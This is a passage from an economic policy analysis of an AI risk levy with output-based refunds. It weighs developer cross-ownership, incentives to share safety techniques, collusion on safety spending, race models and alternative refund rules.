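Google would be in the pool as a developer and also owns part of Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Google will own 13.7% of Anthropic after its stock-market listing, and Amazon 14.7%.

Suppose Google has 10% of the pool and Anthropic has 40%. By the earlier formula for partial ownership, Google's effective charge is 84.5% of t instead of 90%.

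Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, but a financial interest in Anthropic's refund is enough to produce the result. Votes would matter if they let Google direct Anthropic's safety work. If Google owned Anthropic outright, the two would together have half the pool and face half the charge.

The regulator would also have to count investments that can be converted into shares. Amazon holds notes that it can convert into Anthropic shares, and it would own 23.8% of Anthropic if it converted them all. If Amazon's own models had 5% of the pool, its effective charge would be 89% of t counting only its current shares in Anthropic, and about 85% counting the notes as well.

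These effects are small compared with the 40% that a large developer gets back through its own refund. Google's stake lowers the average effective charge by only about half a percentage point. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Google can't own more than 14.99% of Anthropic. Anthropic's effective charge doesn't change, because it gains nothing from Google's refund.

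The commercial ties could also lead the regulator to count some output twice. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic pays cloud companies about 16% of each dollar it earns through them. If Anthropic counted all of a $1 sale through Google and Google counted its 16 cents, the sale would earn refunds on $1.16 of output.

### Whether developers would share safety techniques

Suppose a developer with 40% of the pool finds a training method that lowers risk intensity by Δ and costs nothing to use. If it keeps the method secret, it saves 0.6·t·q·Δ on the levy. If all the developers adopt the method and it works equally well for each, the first developer saves nothing on the levy, as in the earlier three-firm example.

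With a levy of 10, total output of 100 units and a Δ of 1, the inventor saves 240 if it alone uses the method. The pool shrinks, so the other large developer loses 160 and the three small ones lose 80 between them. If the inventor then gives the method to the other large developer, the inventor loses 160 of its 240. If it instead gives the method to a developer with 5% of the pool, it loses only 20.

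A small developer has more reason to sell what it finds. If it has 5% of the pool, keeping the method to itself saves it 47.5. Licensing the method to one of the large developers costs it 20 in lost refunds, but the large developer would pay up to 240 for the license. We therefore expect small developers and outside research firms to sell safety techniques more readily than the leaders would.

But rivals can copy many safety techniques from a research paper, so the inventors may have to choose between publishing them without payment and keeping them secret. Developers have other reasons to publish, since their researchers want recognition and an accident at one company could bring stricter rules for all of them. The pool wouldn't remove these reasons, but it would make publishing more expensive, especially for a large developer.

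### Telling cooperation from a pact

Developers might also agree on how much safety work to do. Suppose lowering risk intensity by x costs x²/2 per unit of output and the levy is again 10. Acting alone, each of the two largest developers lowers its intensity by 6. If they decide together, their combined 80% share of the pool reduces the effective charge to 2, so each lowers its intensity by only 2.

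Each of the two companies gains 320 a year from this pact, net of the higher levy it pays. The other three gain 640 between them without joining, because more money goes into the pool. The average effective charge falls from 66.5% to 34.5% of t, so the pact would remove almost half of the remaining incentive.

Some agreements between developers could make AI safer, such as commitments to share reports of dangerous failures or run the same tests before release. One way to distinguish these from agreements to do less safety work is to ask whether the members would still want the agreement if the refund rate were fixed. At a fixed rate, developers would still save money by sharing a good technique, but they would pay the full levy on any extra harm caused by relaxing safety work together. An agreement that is profitable only because the pool is shared is therefore probably an agreement to do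 less safety work.

A regulator could look for more direct evidence in the agreement's terms. A minimum standard leaves each developer free to do better, whereas a limit on safety spending, or a promise not to introduce a safeguard before the others do, stops the most careful developer from doing more. Developers can exchange failure reports and test methods without telling each other how much they plan to spend. The regulator could also check whether independent tests find lower risk after the agreement, although all the models might have improved without it.

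Members could use even a minimum standard to hide a pact, by setting it below what they would have done separately and then treating it as a target. The regulator would need to know roughly how much safety work each developer was doing beforehand.

### Developers outside the pool

A foreign developer might refuse to join the scheme, and a developer that gives its models away might have no sales to count. Either would escape the levy and leave the remaining developers with larger shares of the pool. If the developer with 10% left the five-developer pool, the two largest would each have 44%, and the average effective charge would fall from 66.5% to about 60% of t. If all three small developers left, it would fall to 50%.

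A government could require foreign developers to join the pool if they sell to its residents, and would then have to give them refunds on the same terms. Openly released models are harder to include. The government could charge their developers for the expected harm at release, but without measured output it would have no basis for a refund.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that, in its model, having an open AI model as an alternative lets business customers bargain for lower fees but doesn't change how much they or the AI provider invest in safety. A business that switches to the open model generally ends up with a less safe system because it no longer benefits from the provider's safety training.

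### What models of AI competition imply

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race between developers to build a powerful system. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize if no disaster occurs, and a disaster imposes costs on every developer.

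The main result depends on three numbers. Safety grows with computing power at a rate α, performance grows at a rate β, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. When the developers are identical, making computing power more expensive lowers the probability of disaster if and only if

θ > α/β

If a developer multiplies its spending on both safety and performance by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, doubling the spending multiplies the odds by about 0.84, because the extra safety work doesn't offset the added risk from the extra performance. If θ is 0.5 instead, doubling the spending multiplies the odds by about 1.19. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically and checked their claims for many combinations of values, so they describe the results as robust observations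 rather than mathematical proofs.

The model has no levy or refund, but we can represent their effect by changing the size of the prize. If the prize is V instead of 1, dividing every payoff by V gives the original model, with the price of computing power and the loss from a disaster divided by V. A levy of a fifth of the prize, with no refund, would therefore have the same effect as raising the price of computing power and the loss from a disaster by 25%.

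A refund returns that fifth to a developer with average risk, which cancels the effect. If θ is above α/β, more expensive computing power would have made the race safer, and the refund removes that benefit. If θ is lower, more expensive computing power would have reduced safety, so the refund might help. In both cases the levy adds an incentive that the original model lacks, because a developer that takes more risk pays more. A developer with 40% of the pool pays 60% of t for the added risk.

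Jensen and colleagues also study subsidising computing power for a single developer. Assuming that performance has no value beyond winning the race, a large enough subsidy brings the probability of disaster close to zero, because the rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. But subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes disaster more likely, because the rivals take fewer safety precautions to keep up.

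An output refund also moves money to safer developers, so this warning is relevant. We think it applies less strongly here because a rival that cut corners would pay more in levy. The warning applies more strongly as the effective charge on that rival gets weaker.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, from October 2026, covers everyday errors, such as toxic replies or bad legal advice, but not catastrophic risk. In its model, an AI provider first decides how much to spend on safety and then negotiates fees with several businesses. The businesses can add their own safety training before they face each other in a version of Cournot competition.

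The paper finds that competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because its safety training benefits every customer but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. The main model has a single provider, so a fully refunded levy would return everything the provider paid and have no effect. An appendix suggests that having several providers would lower fees without changing safety investment, as long as customers can't switch easily.

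Another appendix models a provider that is liable for accidents, and we can adapt that model to a levy. The incentive to invest in safety depends on the margin per unit of use (the most any customer would pay, minus costs) multiplied by the accident costs that safety training can reduce. Liability increases these accident costs, but it also cuts the margin, partly because the provider must pay for harm that training can't prevent.

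Suppose the margin is 50 and the provider and its customers already bear reducible costs of 2, so the two multiply to 100. A plain levy adds 2 for harm that training can reduce and 15 for harm that it can't. The margin falls to 35 and reducible costs rise to 4, so the product rises to 35 × 4 = 140. With a refund, a provider with average risk keeps its margin of 50, but if it has 40% of the pool, it counts only 60% of the levy it could avoid. The reducible costs it counts are then 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2, and the product is 50 × 3.2 = 160, so the refund leads to more safety investment than the plain levy.

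If the harm that training can't reduce is only 5, the plain levy gives 45 × 4 = 180 and does better than the refund. A refund is therefore more useful for safety spending when a plain levy would take much of the industry's margin. The refund also keeps use higher, so more of the unavoidable harm occurs.

The paper suggests a different way of returning money, in which a regulator would subsidise the provider's safety investment and partly fund this by taxing the companies in the market. This is closer to Norway's refunds for abatement spending than to an output refund. It would address the provider's underinvestment more directly, but the regulator would have to decide which spending counted as safety.

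### Making a rival's accident costly

Under a shared pool, a developer gains when its rivals take more risk, because they pay more into the pool. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes a rule with the opposite effect. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from inputs such as computing power and revenue.

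Friedman calls this shared residual liability and models it on the funds American insurers use to cover a failed insurer's obligations. He argues that developers would want to monitor each other and share safety tools, because each would have a financial interest in preventing the others' accidents.

An example shows how a refund differs from shared liability. Suppose a developer with 40% of the pool has a tool that would prevent $100 million of expected catastrophic damage at the other large developer, which couldn't pay for any of the damage itself. With a levy of $1 per dollar of harm, sharing the tool shrinks the pool by $100 million, so the first developer loses $40 million in refunds. Under shared liability, if the four remaining developers divide the damage in proportion to their output, the first developer would have to pay 40/60 of it, so sharing the tool saves it $67 million.

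Under a full refund, an industry-wide pact to relax safety work does not increase its members' net levy payments. But under shared liability the group pays for the damage, so developers that decided together would have more reason to be careful.

Under shared liability, once a possible disaster is large enough to bankrupt the whole industry, further damage adds nothing to what the developers expect to pay. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is more than 120 years of combined revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic at $131 billion a year. A formula based on computing power and revenue would also give a developer no credit for being safer than others of its size.

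A government could use a levy for everyday harm and shared liability for catastrophes, which would avoid charging twice for the same risk. A developer that invented a tool to reduce both kinds of harm and shared it with rivals would then lose some of its refund but face less liability for their disasters. Whether it gained by sharing would depend on which kind of harm the tool mainly prevented.

### Which refund rule would fit

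The table compares five refund rules for a pool of five developers with 40, 40, 10, 5 and 5% of output. The fourth column shows what one of the two largest developers loses when it helps the other prevent one unit of harm.

| Rule | Effective charge, 40% developer | Effective charge, 5% developer | Cost of helping the other large developer | What the regulator needs besides risk and output data |
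|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool, levy of t | 0.60t | 0.95t | 0.40t | Nothing more |
| Shared pool, levy of 1.5t | 0.90t | 1.43t | 0.60t | Pool shares by owner, updated often |
| Refund from the others' average risk | t | t | 0.67t | Money for shortfalls |
| Fixed refund rate | t | t | 0 | A forecast of average risk, and money for shortfalls |
| Fixed total refund | t | t | 0 | A budget set in advance |

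Raising the levy in the shared pool would recover most of the lost incentive. If marginal damage is 10 and an amount x of safety work costs x²/2 per unit of output, the net benefit of safety work rises from 43.5 to 48.1 per unit, out of a possible 50. But the small developers would do too much safety work and the large ones still slightly too little. Sharing techniques would also become more expensive, and pool shares change so fast that a levy based on last year's figures could be wrong.

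Basing each developer's refund on the other developers' average risk makes everyone face the full charge. But this method suits the industry poorly, because each large developer's refund would depend mostly on its one large rival's risk. A large developer that helped its rival prevent harm would lose two-thirds of the levy on that harm.

Widening the pool, as Sweden does, seems impractical. To reduce a developer's share of the pool's output from 40% to 5%, the regulator would have to find seven times the current group's output outside that group, and measure it in the same unit.

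Fischer concludes that a fixed subsidy is preferable to a shared pool when firms' shares are large. That is a reason to use one of the last two rules, which expose developers to the full charge and don't penalise them for helping a rival. But a fixed rate would be hard to set for AI. A regulator of power stations can base the rate on similar plants abroad, whereas the companies that build the most capable models would all be in the scheme, leaving no independent group to compare them with. Basing the rate on the developers' own past risk would bring back much of the problem that the fixed rate was meant to avoid.

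Errors in setting the refund rate could also become expensive quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If the regulator had set the refund at 6% of revenue when the levy raised only 5%, the annual shortfall would have grown from $0.3 billion to just over $1 billion.

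For these reasons we would choose a fixed total refund for about five developers. Unlike a fixed rate, a fixed total caps the government's possible loss at the amount it has announced in advance.

A fixed total also limits the damage from a poor measure of output. Suppose OpenAI switched from reporting $50 billion of revenue to reporting $68 billion, while Anthropic stayed at $81 billion. Under a fixed rate of 5%, the government would pay OpenAI an extra $0.9 billion. Under a fixed total of $6.55 billion shared by the two companies, OpenAI would gain about $0.5 billion at Anthropic's expense, and the government's total payment would not change.

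Refunding a fixed total supports output less than refunding a fixed rate per unit. With a fixed total, a developer with 40% of the pool gains only 60% of the average refund from an extra unit, and the average falls as the industry grows. If the government wants to offset market power or keep customers from moving to unregulated models, a fixed rate would work better. If it mainly wants developers to accept the levy, and isn't sure that it should encourage more AI use, the smaller subsidy is an advantage.

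As with a fixed rate, the rule works only if developers believe that the government won't adjust the refund to match what they pay. The government would have to refund the promised total even if successful safety work reduced levy revenue below that amount.
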